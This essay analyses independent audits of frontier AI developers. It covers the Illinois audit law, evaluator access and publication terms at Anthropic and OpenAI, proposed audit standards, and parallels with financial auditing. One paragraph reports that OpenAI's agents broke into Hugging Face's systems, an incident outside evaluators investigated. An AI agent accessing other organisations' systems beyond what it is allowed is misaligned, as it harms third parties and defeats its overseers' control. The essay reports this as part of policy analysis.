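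Each developer writes its own framework, which lets it influence how hard its audit is to pass. The law specifies which subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities. But if one developer promises 30 attempts at each hacking task, another promises "appropriate testing", and both make only 20 attempts, the auditor has to report a deviation by the first and may find nothing wrong with the second. Customers and the press can criticise vague promises because the frameworks are published, but such promises make the audit easier to pass.

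"Substantially complied" is also imprecise. A developer that ran 38 of 40 promised tests would probably pass if the missing two were minor, but perhaps not if they concerned biological weapons. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Existing audit standards cover how to gather evidence and document a conclusion. But there is no generally accepted standard for deciding whether a model's safety tests were good enough, so the law has created demand for one.

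### What the members would fight over

A committee writing such a standard would have to settle at least six points on which some members have a strong interest in vague wording. The examples in the table are invented.

| Point | Who would probably hold out | Weak wording | Wording an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | developers with trade secrets | "appropriate access" | the same systems and data as the developer's own risk team, except for listed categories |
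| Independence | consultancies that sell developers other services | "manage conflicts of interest" | no shares in the developer and no other business with it |
| Payment | developers that want to choose their auditor | "fees should not impair objectivity" | an outside fund chooses and pays the auditor |
| Publication | developers worried about customers and investors | "share findings as agreed" | the auditor publishes its conclusions within 60 days, without needing approval |
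| Redaction | developers, and customers whose data might appear | "protect confidential information" | only listed categories, with every cut marked |
| Level of assurance | small developers, and auditors who fear lawsuits | "suitable confidence" | a named level, with minimum evidence for each |

The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, describes practices for third-party assessments "where appropriate". These vague phrases may reflect inexperience as much as bargaining, since few evaluators had worked inside AI companies when the texts appeared.

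Balance rules would not stop developers from blocking precise clauses. Under IEEE's rules, developers could hold a third of the votes, which is enough to defeat a draft if they vote together. They would lose little by defeating it, because without a standard they negotiate separately with each evaluator and can turn down anyone whose terms they dislike. The Illinois law makes this alternative slightly worse for them from 2028 by requiring them to have an auditor, but they can still choose which one.

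### Terms that evaluators have negotiated

The access agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with evaluators in autumn 2026 show how companies and evaluators settle these points without a standard. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent evaluation but, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out, does not say how to carry it out. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for evaluators working inside a company (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR via Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

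Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. OpenAI negotiated different terms with each of four evaluators, two of which, Apollo and Transluce, are in the table. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, sets out Transluce's terms in detail.

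| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | no veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | needs Anthropic's approval |
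| Apollo at OpenAI | selected models, records and staff, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | a handful of models and selected evaluations, over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

One of the largest differences between audits is the evaluators' access to staff. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or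 Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator and, in many cases, approving the evaluator's staff. Some variation makes sense, because checking a set of tests requires less access than investigating a whole training run. But thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois will require that audit, so these pilots give little practice for it.

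Payment is a problem even when developers want independent auditors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond the cost of computing and equipment. The Illinois bill forbade fees that depend on the audit's results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

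Banning such fees does not remove the financial pressure on auditors. Suppose an auditor earns €2 million a year from a developer, and the contract has an 80% chance of being renewed each year. The auditor can expect another four years of work (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …), worth €8 million. If a harsh report would end the relationship, the auditor would lose that money, even though this year's fee is safe. Having someone else choose the auditor would solve this, but developers might reasonably worry about letting in people they had not vetted for security.

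Publication rights were a major point of dispute. Reuters' sources said both developers were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay can protect the public when a finding would help attackers, but a delay with no fixed limit lets the developer decide when bad news comes out.

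A right to publish may not be enough if evaluators need the developer's goodwill. In summer 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told readers that they had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions in response to those comments, but that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced what they wrote and redacted. A standard that guaranteed access would reduce that fear.

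Anthropic can redact only material in narrow categories agreed with METR in advance, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any "non-public information", which could include most of what Transluce's staff see. Even narrow categories can cover important evidence. In its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

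### Standards that auditors have proposed

Evaluators have started writing standards themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents organisations in the field, publishes a set of operating conditions called AEF-1 and says that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum also asks developers to give evaluators access equal to that of their own highly privileged employees, to limit redactions in time and purpose, and to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits.

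The letter's terms are stricter than those in most of the agreements, as one would expect when only one side writes the text, and developers can ignore them. However, Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, though it did not get everything the letter asks for. Readers could then compare audits carried out on different terms.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a scale for making such comparisons. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit with $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four assurance levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2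 as a near-term goal for leading developers.

Named levels could make agreement easier, because a committee can define all four and leave lawmakers, customers or insurers to decide which one a developer must reach. The definitions would still need to specify minimum evidence, or an auditor could label three days of interviews an AAL-2 audit. A low level could also become the norm. If an AAL-1 audit costs €1 million and an AAL-2 audit costs €5 million, a developer has little reason to buy the more expensive one unless its customers know the difference.

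### What happened in financial auditing

Financial auditors faced similar conflicts of interest for decades. Until 2002, a board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the accountants' professional body, wrote the audit standards for US public companies. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress moved this job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified accountants. The US securities regulator appoints the members and approves the board's standards, and fees on public companies fund most of the board's work.

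The new board began by adopting the profession's existing standards on an interim basis in 2003, and it kept many of them for years. The main early changes were in enforcement and incentives. The board inspected audit firms, the law stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, and independent directors took over hiring the auditor. Companies still paid for their own audits.

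Studies have found benefits from the inspections. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that foreign auditors of US-listed companies reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and more often warned that a client might fail, if their governments let the board inspect them. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

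In Lamoreaux's comparison, both groups had to follow the same audit standards, so better wording can't explain the difference. An AI audit standard may therefore achieve little unless somebody inspects the auditors. Inspection does not guarantee good audits. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. The staff choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

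The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which decides what US companies must report in their accounts, has changed its approval threshold several times. It started in 1973 with seven members and required five votes. Its trustees lowered the threshold to four in 1977, raised it back to five around 1990 after companies complained about expensive new standards, and returned it to four in 2002 to speed up decisions. The board later shrank to five members for a few years and required three votes.

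Requiring one more vote makes a large difference on such a small board. If each of seven members independently has a 60% chance of supporting a draft, it gets at least four votes 71% of the time but at least five only 42% of the time. A higher threshold may change the drafts instead of stopping them, and it is hard to tell from the board's history which happened. The 2002 change, for example, came in the same year as the new audit law, and the board's members and agenda also changed over time.

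FASB's members are full-time and must leave their previous jobs, so they have less vested interest than developers voting on how outsiders will audit them. The threshold would probably matter more on an AI committee. Neither American board is a consensus committee of interested parties, so both are alternatives to consensus rather than ways to improve it.

Financial auditors can also check accounts against established accounting standards, while AI auditors often have to judge a safety claim without an agreed measure of safety. There are thousands of public companies but only a handful of leading AI developers. An accounting firm can usually afford to lose one client, but a specialist AI auditor that loses one might lose a large part of its income. With so few developers, researchers will also struggle to measure whether AI audits work, because they can't compare large groups of audited and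 unaudited companies as they did in finance.
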